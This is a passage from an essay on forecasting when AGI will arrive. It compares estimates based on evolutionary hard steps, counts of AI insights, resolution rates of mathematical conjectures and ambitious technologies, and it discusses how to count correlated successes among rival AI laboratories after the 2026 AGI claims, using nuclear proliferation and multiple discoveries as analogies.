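Two forecasters who both claim to know nothing could thus remain almost certain of opposite conclusions. Spiegel and Turner prefer the logarithmic prior, which expresses ignorance of even the rate's order of magnitude. But they had to choose a minimum rate, which in this table is one origin per trillion years. Lowering it to a rate at which life arises about once in the observable universe would raise the 12% to more than a third.

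Finding a second origin of life would help much more than dating the first more accurately. If researchers found life on Mars with a separate origin, very low rates would become much less likely under the logarithmic prior, because our existence guarantees that we find life on Earth but not on Mars.

### Rare intelligence?

Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping's *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) instead estimates this together with the rate at which life arises. It finds that microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago favour a very fast origin of life over a very slow one by a factor of at least 2.8. With disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago, the factor is 8.7. Both are below 10, the conventional threshold for strong evidence.

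Kipping's factors do not depend on a person's prior, but someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against a fast origin would still be at about 350 to 1 against it after applying the factor of 2.8.

Kipping finds odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely appear again if Earth's history were rerun. Because intelligence took billions of years to evolve on Earth, he can rule out that it typically evolves much faster, but not that it typically takes vastly longer. These odds are close to even, so they should change a forecaster's estimate very little.

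Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) are more pessimistic in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They extend Spiegel and Turner's method to four successive transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and language and intelligence. After correcting for the fact that all four had to happen in time for us to observe them, they find that the expected waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

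More transitions provide more data, but the dates on Earth still count only against very short waits, not very long ones, because the corrected probability of the dates stays above zero however long the expected waits become. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use logarithmic priors, which give equal weight to every factor of ten, so the answer depends on the longest wait the forecaster allows. Suppose he allows up to 10²⁰ years for one transition, and the dates effectively rule out waits much shorter than a billion years. Of the eleven factors of ten that remain, ten lie above ten billion years, so most of his updated probability falls on waits longer than the Earth's lifetime. Lowering the maximum wait would weaken this conclusion.

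One argument for very long waits is based on what blind chance would have to achieve. A protein with 300 parts has over 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, and random search would never find the right one. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences that fold reliably, but there was no evolution before life began. Forecasters should therefore take enormous waits seriously for the origin of life. The argument is less convincing for intelligence, which evolved in animals that natural selection had already been improving for hundreds of millions of years.

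Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their conclusion would be overturned if, for example, something other than rare chance events explained why the transitions took hundreds of millions of years.

### Waiting for oxygen

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because the Earth was unsuitable for them until recently.

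Mills and colleagues' main example is oxygen. People can't live permanently where the air has less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached such levels reliably only around 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals needed oxygen too, though much less of it. Carter had treated the whole history of the Earth as time in which humans could have evolved. If Mills and colleagues are right, humans could have evolved only during a much shorter period, and our late arrival doesn't show that intelligence was unlikely to evolve.

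Supporters of hard steps can reply that the leading candidates each happened only once. These are usually the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. They are also spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the model predicts. Mills and colleagues accept that this fits the model, but give other reasons why an event might look unique. The first success may have taken all the available space or changed the planet so much that a second could not happen. For instance, the oxygen that early microbes released destroyed the conditions in which life began.

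Other successes may also have disappeared. The ancestors of plants and algae gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing bacteria, and an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar around 100 million years ago. Biologists long believed that the first case was the only one among complex cells. *Paulinella* has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants, and if it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about it.

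Mills and colleagues show that a forecaster can explain the same dates without the hard-steps model, so the dates are weaker evidence for rare intelligence than Carter believed. They don't claim to have refuted the model. They also propose a test that avoids the selection effect. Astronomers may soon be able to study the atmospheres of many Earth-like planets. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on the older ones, at least the early steps were probably not hard.

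### From evolution to engineers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". This is correct, but readers could easily take it to support more than it does. Shulman and Bostrom mean that the premise about evolution is still supported despite selection effects, strongly under the self-indication assumption and perhaps moderately under the self-sampling assumption. The argument still needs another premise to get from what evolution produced to what engineers can build.

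One approach is to have computers repeat what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶. At the rate of progress they assumed, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, supercomputers would take about a century to reach the low end of that range.

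Engineers could evolve intelligence with less computation than natural evolution required, because they would select for intelligence alone, while evolution also had to select for surviving parasites, hunger and cold. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If computing power grows tenfold every 6.7 years, the difference between 5 and 25 orders of magnitude is 134 years of growth. Even if computing power quadrupled every year, the difference would be 33 years.

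Luck adds to the uncertainty. If brains capable of human-level intelligence evolved on only one in a trillion planets that already had simple nervous systems, engineers who copied evolution might have to repeat the search a trillion times. That would add twelve factors of ten, or 80 years at the slower pace. Luck in the origin of life or of complex cells matters much less, since engineers can start with computers and electricity. The evidence from octopuses and crows is therefore more useful for AI than the early start of life, because it concerns the part of the search that engineers might have to repeat.

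Engineers may find a method quite unlike evolution, just as they built aeroplanes without flapping wings. Evolution would then give some reason to think that a search for intelligence can succeed, but it wouldn't measure how fast people search. It took four billion years, perhaps because it depended on rare luck or slowly rising oxygen, and neither can be converted into years of research. A forecaster who wants a date has to look at how long people have taken to solve hard problems.

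## Larger samples of less similar events: AI insights, conjectures and ambitious technologies

A forecaster who counts all the hard problems people have solved can have dozens of cases instead of two or three, which makes the estimated rate far more certain. The 95% limits on the expected count differ by a factor of 30 after two events, but by a factor of only 1.6 after eighty, when they are about 63 and 100. But the rate now describes something other than AGI, such as proving a theorem, and the forecaster has to guess how the two are connected.

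### Counting insights

The Median Group, a research organisation, built a forecasting model on the premise that AI progresses through *insights*, which it defines as fundamental advances in understanding that make AI more capable without using more resources. If AGI needs a certain number of insights, a forecaster can ask how many of them researchers have already found, how fast they find them and how many remain.

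To estimate the pace of insights, the group listed past discoveries with their dates and counted those it judged at least as significant as long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 neural network design that can retain information over long sequences. According to Epoch AI's review, the group then fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945 and assumed that insights would keep arriving at that pace.

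The straight-line fit is slightly surprising, because the number of AI researchers grew enormously over those decades. Perhaps each insight took more work than the one before, in which case the pace will drop if the field stops growing. Or perhaps the list is missing recent insights whose importance wasn't yet obvious, and the real pace is faster. Epoch AI also notes that the pace could fall if researchers found the easiest insights first, or rise if more investment speeds up the search.

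The pace of discovery matters much less than the number of insights still missing. Suppose researchers have found 80 insights and find another every year.

| Insights AGI needs | Share already found | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 89% | 10 years |
| 100 | 80% | 20 years |
| 160 | 50% | 80 years |
| 800 | 10% | 720 years |

A 25% faster pace would cut the wait in the third row from 80 years to 64. The difference between rows is much larger, and the 80 known insights don't help us choose a row, because the absence of AGI shows only that the total is above 80.

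The forecaster therefore needs a prior over the total. Users of the model can enter their own beliefs about the share already found, or they can use a Pareto distribution. With *K* insights found and no AGI yet, the Pareto distribution gives a probability of (*K*/*x*)^α that AGI needs more than *x* insights. A small α puts a lot of probability on enormous totals. In the example with 80 insights, the choice of α has these effects:

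| α | AGI within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 33 years |
| 1 | 11% | 80 years |
| 0.22 | 3% | about 1,800 years |

Epoch AI reads the Median Group's model as giving a 4% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. An α of 0.22 roughly reproduces this. If the count starts from zero in 1945 and the forecast from the end of 2020, it gives 3%, 7% and 15%. (This α is inferred from the percentages.)

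The number of insights cancels out of this calculation. If researchers found *K* insights in *T* years, they will have *K*(1 + *t*/*T*) after another *t* years, and the chance that AGI still needs more than that is

(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−α)

This is Sevilla and Erdil's formula with α in place of the number of past events. A stricter list with 40 insights, one every two years, would give the same forecast as the list with 80. The large sample therefore adds almost nothing to a simple count of years, and the result depends on α. α also corresponds to Davidson's number of virtual successes, for which he considered 0.5 to 1 sensible. A value of 0.22 is well below that range, which is why the median is so late.

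### Progress without insights

The model assumes that computing power alone won't be enough to keep advancing AI. The results of scaling have cast doubt on this assumption. OpenAI's GPT-3 had nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but over a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly couldn't. A forecaster who counted only insights would have recorded hardly any progress between the two.

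A defender could reasonably count the discovery that scaling works as an insight, along with the later methods for training models to reason step by step. But then the most important insight on the list would be that researchers can make progress by spending more on compute.

More compute might also reduce the number of insights that AGI needs. In the example above, if larger training runs lowered the total from 160 to 120, the wait would fall from 80 years to 40 even if the rate of discovery stayed the same. The model can't represent this. Epoch AI's staff gave the model an average weight of 3%. They gave 50% to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates how much compute AGI would need and treats better algorithms as a way of saving compute. Cotra's model gives a 47% chance of AGI by 2050.

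AGI may still require new insights. Scaling could take AI most of the way there and then stall until someone has one. But a forecaster can't find out how likely that is by counting the insights people have had since 1945.

### Conjectures on Wikipedia

Mathematical conjectures are a cleaner sample, because each has a precise statement and usually a known date. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020.

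Many of the conjectures were still open. Leaving those out would make mathematicians look much faster than they are, so AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 20 years and another after 100, while two others are still open after 50 and 150 years. At 20 years, one of the four is solved, so the unsolved share falls to 3/4. The conjecture that is only 50 years old then drops out of the count, because nobody knows how much longer it will stay open. At 100 years, one of the remaining two is solved, which halves the share to 3/8. An estimated 3/8 of conjectures therefore stay open for more than a century, whereas counting only the two solved ones would give an estimate of zero.

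In the real data, the share of conjectures still unsolved decays exponentially with a half-life of 117 years. The chance that an open conjecture is resolved in the next year is therefore 1 − 2^(−1/117), or about 1/170.

Bergal lists several ways memory might distort the estimated rate at which conjectures are solved. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimate too high. But conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make it too low. There are also few data points at the long end of the curve.

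Davidson included mathematical conjectures as a reference class because AGI might depend on one deep insight, such as an algorithmic breakthrough. With a first-trial probability of 1/170, he gets a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100. He thinks this class has the best data of all his classes, but he ranks it as the least informative because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

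Davidson's use of the number also doesn't match the fitted exponential curve. We would expect an exponential curve if every conjecture had the same constant chance of being resolved each year. Seventy years of failure would then be no reason to lower the estimate, and the chance for the ten years from 2027 would be 5.7%. With one virtual success, Davidson's formula lowers it to 4.0%. His formula also implies that a quarter of conjectures would still be open after 507 years, compared with 234 years on the fitted curve. The extra caution makes sense for AGI, which may not belong with the conjectures at all, but it doesn't come from the conjecture data.

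Mathematicians can also resolve a conjecture by disproving it. In 1966, for example, a computer search found a counterexample to Euler's 1769 conjecture about sums of powers. For AGI, however, the equivalent of a disproof would be a proof that nobody can build it.

### When AI writes the proofs

The rate of 1/170 mostly describes people working without AI, but by 2026 many mathematicians were using it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying levels of autonomy, solved over half the problems in First Proof. Mathematicians had already answered these research questions but not yet published the answers, so solving them showed ability without adding to the number of resolved conjectures.

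The problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website, are closer to the AI Impacts sample because many are really open. Scientific American reports that language models have mostly helped with these problems through an advanced form of literature search. In many other cases, the models combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two, a model produced an original, valid proof of an unsolved problem with little human input.

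These kinds of help affect the count differently. If a model finds that somebody solved an "open" problem in 1980, the correct resolution date is 1980, and the past rate of solutions was higher than recorded. Only a new proof raises the present rate. Before counting an AI proof, a forecaster needs to know whether it is correct, whether it is new and how much of it came from a person. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

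The two original proofs are a minimum, and the models have improved. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Two anecdotes can't establish a rate, though Gowers is well placed to judge how hard the problems were. Some mathematicians interviewed by Live Science thought AI might soon solve hard conjectures on a massive scale, while others doubted its short-term abilities.

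AI may also have led more people to try. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer support company and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier. In 2024 he took six months off to work on mathematics, partly because language models were becoming so capable, and he is now one of the most active commenters on Bloom's site.

If all this tripled the old rate, the chance that a given conjecture is resolved within ten years would rise from 6% to 16%. However, most Erdős problems are far more obscure than the conjectures on Wikipedia, so rapid progress on them needn't mean that the famous conjectures will be resolved three times as fast.

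It is also unclear whether a forecaster should put a higher rate into Davidson's model. His imaginary person has been isolated since 1956 and knows nothing about AI proofs, so 1/170 is still a fair number for them to use. Anyone who raises it because of those proofs is using the abilities of current AI to forecast AI. They would learn more by using the proofs to estimate directly how close AGI is than by using them to adjust a rate for conjectures.

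### Eleven successes

Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. In a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he lists eleven examples (counting DNA twice) of how far research has come within a few decades.

| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons and quanta unknown, 1895 | Standard model of particle physics, 1970 | 75 |
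| Strong nuclear force unknown, 1930 | Atom bomb, 1945 | 15 |
| Leading chemists doubt Lavoisier's account of elements, 1789 | Periodic table, 1871 | 82 |
| Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Relationship of DNA, RNA and proteins understood, 1957 | 30 |
| Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Rapid sequencing and gene editing, 2020 | 93 |
| Folk remedies for most infections, 1900 | Most of today's classes of antibiotics on sale, 1962 | 62 |
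| No controlled powered flight, 1900 | Moon landing and jumbo jet, 1969 | 69 |
| First general-purpose digital computer, 1945 | Over 3 billion internet users, 2015 | 70 |
| First solar panel, 1881 | 2.6% of the world's electricity, 2017 | 136 |
| Electrification begins in the US and Britain, 1880 | Electrification complete, 1960 | 80 |
| First commercial steam engine, 1712 | 80% of American power, 1860 | 148 |

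The median is 75 years and the mean is 78. Davidson says a naive reading would put the first-trial probability for AGI between 1/100 and 1/50.

The last four examples measure the time from a working machine to its wide use, rather than the time it takes to invent one. The equivalent period for AGI would start when somebody builds it. Without those four examples, the median falls to 69 years and the mean to 61.

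The end points are also chosen with hindsight. Nobody in 1895 set out to find the standard model, since physicists didn't yet know of most of its particles. AI researchers, by contrast, named their goal at the start, and Davidson acknowledges that explicit goals may succeed less often than open-ended exploration.

### Adding the failures

A more serious problem is that every project on Davidson's list succeeded. AI Impacts kept unsolved conjectures in its sample, but Davidson's list omits unachieved goals such as fusion power, which researchers have pursued since the 1950s without building a commercial plant.

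Completion times of successful projects can greatly understate how long ambitious projects take on average. Suppose that many fields each began pursuing an ambitious goal a hundred years ago, with a 1/300 chance of success each year. The average wait would be 300 years. But the projects that have succeeded by now would have taken only 47 years on average, because any that needed more than a hundred are still unfinished. Someone who looked only at the successes would underestimate the average wait by a factor of about six.

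To estimate a rate, a forecaster should divide the number of successes by the total years of effort, including years spent on failures. The eleven successes took 860 years in total, or one success per 78 years. The table adds hypothetical projects that each failed after a hundred years.

| Failed projects added | Total years of effort | Successes per year | Chance of success within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
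| 0 | 860 | 1/78 | 72% |
| 11 | 1,960 | 1/178 | 43% |
| 17 | 2,560 | 1/233 | 35% |
| 33 | 4,160 | 1/378 | 23% |
| 100 | 10,860 | 1/987 | 10% |

Davidson knows about this bias and divides his cautious estimate by three to allow for it. In the table, this corresponds to about 17 failures for 11 successes. He doesn't count actual failures, so a forecaster who believes that ambitious projects usually fail could easily justify a much larger correction.

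He gives two reasons for not making it larger. Researchers abandon hopeless projects, so a field that lasts for decades is probably promising. Most experts also think that AGI is feasible, which makes it more like the successes. The first reason has some force, but people can work on a difficult problem for a very long time, as alchemists did when they tried for centuries to make gold.

A better sample would start with goals instead of results. Davidson suggests collecting technologies that people predicted between about 1850 and 1920 and that seemed wildly ambitious then, and finding out what share were achieved. This sample would include the failures, provided that failed predictions are as easy to find as famous successes.

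### Applying the same reasoning to other technologies

If we assign AGI a decent probability because a serious field is trying to build it, we should do the same for other fields' ambitious goals. Davidson therefore checks whether his method would predict an implausible number of world-changing inventions.

He supposes that researchers were pursuing ten potentially transformative technologies in 2020, which makes a hundred trials over ten years. If we expect at most half a success, the average chance per trial is at most 1/200. If we expect at most a quarter of a success, it is at most 1/400. His limits for the first-trial probability are higher, at 1/100 and 1/300. The two sets of numbers agree if people had already worked on each technology for about a century, because a hundred failures lower 1/100 to 1/200 and 1/300 to 1/400. With only fifty years of failures, the limits would be 1/150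 and 1/350.

The check is evidence against his more optimistic estimates. If each of the ten technologies currently had a 1/50 chance per year of arriving, we should expect about two to arrive per decade, which is as many as the transformations he counts in the past 10,000 years.

A related worry is that the method would also give a fair chance of creating things like the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that a forecaster would use different inputs for those, because no serious field is looking for the stone, people began searching for it long ago, and it is much more likely to be impossible.

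But the calculation limits only the average of the ten chances. If AGI had a chance of 1/50 a year and the other nine technologies had 1/300 each, the expected number of successes per decade would still be 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. So someone with good reasons to think AGI is easier than the rest can give it a high estimate and still pass the check. The limit also depends on how many technologies are on the list. With thirty instead of ten, the average chance would have to be below 1/600. Davidson thinks the check is highly relevant in principle, but he puts very little trust in the numbers he gets from it.

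## Whether several laboratories' successes count as separate cases

Every forecast so far has been based on a count of zero AI creation events. Since September 2026, some prominent people have said that the count is at least one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that day that the AGI era had begun, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. He had already announced its arrival in March, citing the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, 2026). Repeated announcements of the same event make it hard to count.

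Brockman's prediction was more cautious than his slogan. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* says that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. The AGI Society complains that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

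### Two scores for one model

Much of the argument is about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. An AI system gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra.

The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so Astra could reuse earlier work. This helped far more than extra reasoning did, and Astra scored 96.7% under the adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting.

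Which score is right depends on the question. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison, with both models on that harness, is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large jump. The adapter seems more reasonable for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness too.

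ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI, and it says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work.

### Zero or one

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition the count is still zero. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is easier to satisfy because of the word "most". Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a workflow. Those scores don't seem high enough to meet OpenAI's definition, but it is hard to be sure without human scores on the same tasks.

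Davidson's definition also requires AGI to cost no more than a human. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would have paid people to complete over a thousand games, many more than the test contains. Astra therefore fails the price condition on the benchmark where it matches human ability. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $4.00 per task on a broad index of AI ability, compared with $6.24 for the original, so cheaper computing alone might someday raise the number of observed successes from zero to one.

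On the day of the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, called the system impressive but said that nobody knows how robust its abilities are (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also mentioned ten tasks on which he and Miles Brundage had bet at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

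The consultancy Forrester does count Astra as AGI, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* replies that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. This is a fair criticism of using the bet as a test, since most people couldn't pass if it demanded exceptional achievement. But Marcus's point about robustness doesn't depend on the bet, and success on a benchmark of closed games can't refute it.

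By November the argument had moved on to superintelligence. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof had passed several independent technical checks by 27 November, but that the Clay Institute, which offers a prize for a proof, had not yet recognised it. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. Proving a great theorem is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but if a definition requires virtually every cognitive task, whether a system meets it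 also depends on the tasks it does worst.

Counting one event instead of none changes the estimated long-run rate less than the heated dispute might suggest. With no events in seventy years, the upper 95% limit on the rate is 5.3% a year, and with one event it is 8.0%. The lower limit rises from zero to about one event per 2,800 years, because a single success, unlike any number of failures, shows that the rate is above zero.

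### Three companies in eleven weeks

Suppose a forecaster accepts that the original Astra was AGI. He then has to decide what to do about its rivals. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) describes how quickly they caught up. By the time OpenAI announced its successor on 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten Astra on some coding benchmarks and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on the general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The November scores were:

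| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | about 57 |

Anyone who calls the original Astra AGI because of its general ability would struggle to explain why the other four models don't qualify, although the index doesn't measure AGI. Within eleven weeks, their count has gone from one model to five, or to three if they count companies.

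Five events would give a much more precise estimate of the rate than one. After one event in seventy years, the 95% interval runs from one per 2,800 years to one per 13 years. After five, it runs from one per 43 years to one per 6 years. Counting three companies' releases of similar products in the same autumn as separate events would make the forecaster seem to have learned a great deal about how often people create AGI.

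The calculation is wrong because it assumes the five events are independent. All three companies build on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In 2024 OpenAI showed that training models to reason step by step lets them solve much harder problems, and its rivals had their own reasoning models within months. The companies also watch one another's releases and time their own accordingly.

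Hardware is a partial exception. Huang said that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Fortune (2026), while Google trained Gemini 4 Argon, another model in the same family as Carbon, on processors of its own design. But thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the rest of Argon's training used the usual kinds of data and typical methods. The difference in chips doesn't make the two models independent experiments, because they were otherwise trained in much the same way.

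### Effective sample size

Similarly, survey researchers who interview five members of one family about politics get much less information than they would from five strangers. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the linked ones.

Let each result have variance σ². The average of *n* independent results has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of results has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger:

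(σ²/*n*) · (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

An average of *m* independent results would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five laboratories with a correlation of 0.9 therefore count as 5/4.6, or about 1.1 cases. The 0.9 is an assumption for illustration, and the table shows how much the count depends on it.

| Laboratories | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
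|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.10 |

If the correlation between laboratories' outcomes is *r*, the effective number of independent laboratories can't exceed 1/*r*, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand successful laboratories would count as fewer than two independent ones.

Nobody can measure the correlation *r* from a single cluster of successes. That would require watching the same laboratories attempt many breakthroughs and seeing how often they succeeded or failed together. But even a modest correlation removes much of the extra information, so counting five successes as five separate cases is a mistake even if the forecaster doesn't know the exact value of *r*.

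The correction applies to failures as well. Suppose five laboratories work for ten years without success. Treating these as fifty independent trials would put the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per trial at about 6%. If all five lacked the same idea, so that their results within each year had a correlation of 0.9, the fifty trials would be equivalent to about eleven independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 24%. Counting every laboratory's failures separately therefore makes estimates too pessimistic, just as counting every success separately makes them too optimistic.

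The one good argument for counting the companies separately is that a second success shows the first wasn't a fluke of one team or one lucky training run. If Google can match Astra on different chips within weeks, whatever made Astra possible was widely available. This helps explain why the event happened in 2026, but it adds very little evidence about how often such events happen.

### A rate that changed

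One constant rate can't describe both the seventy years before Astra and the eleven weeks after it. If we again assume that Astra was AGI, and count only each company's first qualifying model, two more companies succeeded in 75 days, a rate of almost ten a year. At that rate, we would expect nearly 700 successes in the previous seventy years. At a rate of one success per seventy years, the chance of at least two more within 75 days is about four in a million.

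So the rate must have risen sharply, or the later successes must have depended on the first, and probably both happened. The conditions for building such a system came together in the years before 2026, and then several companies could build one. A cluster of successes is therefore better evidence of shared preconditions than of a high underlying frequency.

The chance per year before the first success, which the models of Laplace and Davidson estimate, is therefore also weak evidence about the pace afterwards. A forecaster who wants to know how many AGI systems will follow the first should start a new count from the date of the first.

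### Eight nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because the dates are well known and every state had strong reasons to keep its methods secret.

| State | First nuclear test | Years after the previous newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 3.1 |
| France | February 1960 | 7.4 |
| China | October 1964 | 4.7 |
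| India | May 1974 | 9.6 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 24.0 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 8.4 |

No state had tested an atomic bomb before 1945, and then three did so in just over seven years. Nobody could have built one before physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, so the short gaps between these tests don't show that states have a high natural tendency to invent atomic bombs.

The tests weren't independent either. British scientists worked on the American project, and Soviet spies inside it supplied so much detail that the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. The Soviet Union later helped China until the two governments fell out. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, and Pakistan enriched uranium using centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands. Eight successful programmes are evidence that a determined state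 can build a bomb once somebody has shown how, but they count as far fewer than eight independent inventions.

The gaps between countries' first nuclear weapons got longer, although the physics became easier to learn. By the 1970s most of the countries that could have built a bomb had decided not to, and a treaty and export controls made it harder for the rest. The pace after the first success depended on who wanted the weapon and who could stop them, and no one could have estimated either from the difficulty of the original project.

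AI companies have so far followed one another within weeks rather than years, but politics or safety worries could slow them too. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. If the original Astra was AGI, its unreleased successor presumably was as well, and a count of released products would miss it. The list of nuclear tests similarly omits South Africa, which built six bombs and dismantled them without ever acknowledging a test.

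### Discoveries that several people make at once

In science, several people often reach the same result at about the same time without copying one another. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention becomes likely once the earlier inventions it needs exist and enough capable people are working on the problem.

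In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Robert Merton studied 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had five or more. Counting each discoverer as a separate case would give more than 650 cases instead of 264.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that a Poisson distribution with an average of one discoverer per discovery fits these figures fairly well. For 264 multiple discoveries, it predicts 184 with two discoverers, 61 with three, 15 with four and about 4 with more. Its only large error is that it predicts too few of the largest groups. Price compared the process to blindfolded people reaching at random for ripe apples, where several people reach for some apples and nobody reaches for others.

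Price's picture does not justify treating rival discoverers as fully independent, because they are independent only once the apple is ripe. Even if Bell and Gray did not influence each other, neither could have invented the telephone in 1776. Two laboratories that never exchanged an employee or read each other's papers could likewise succeed in the same year because computing power had become cheap enough for both. Their dates would be strongly correlated, and a forecaster would learn from them mostly when the conditions were right.

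Whether a list of multiple discoveries counts two people as having found "the same" thing depends on how loosely the discovery is described, much as the number of AGI systems depends on the definition of AGI. Merton also thought that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by several if the others hadn't given up when they saw the result in print. AI companies have little reason to give up, because a rival's success shows them that there is something to sell. Clusters of similar successes should therefore look larger in AI than in science, even if the conditions for success develop no faster.

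## Why the estimates disagree, and how to choose a reference class

Forecasters have counted failed years, economic transformations, insights, conjectures and inventions, and each count gives a different chance of AGI. To make the results comparable, the table applies each method to the ten years from 2027 to 2036 and assumes that nobody builds AGI before 2027. The rows on economic transformations give the chance of another transformation from any cause.

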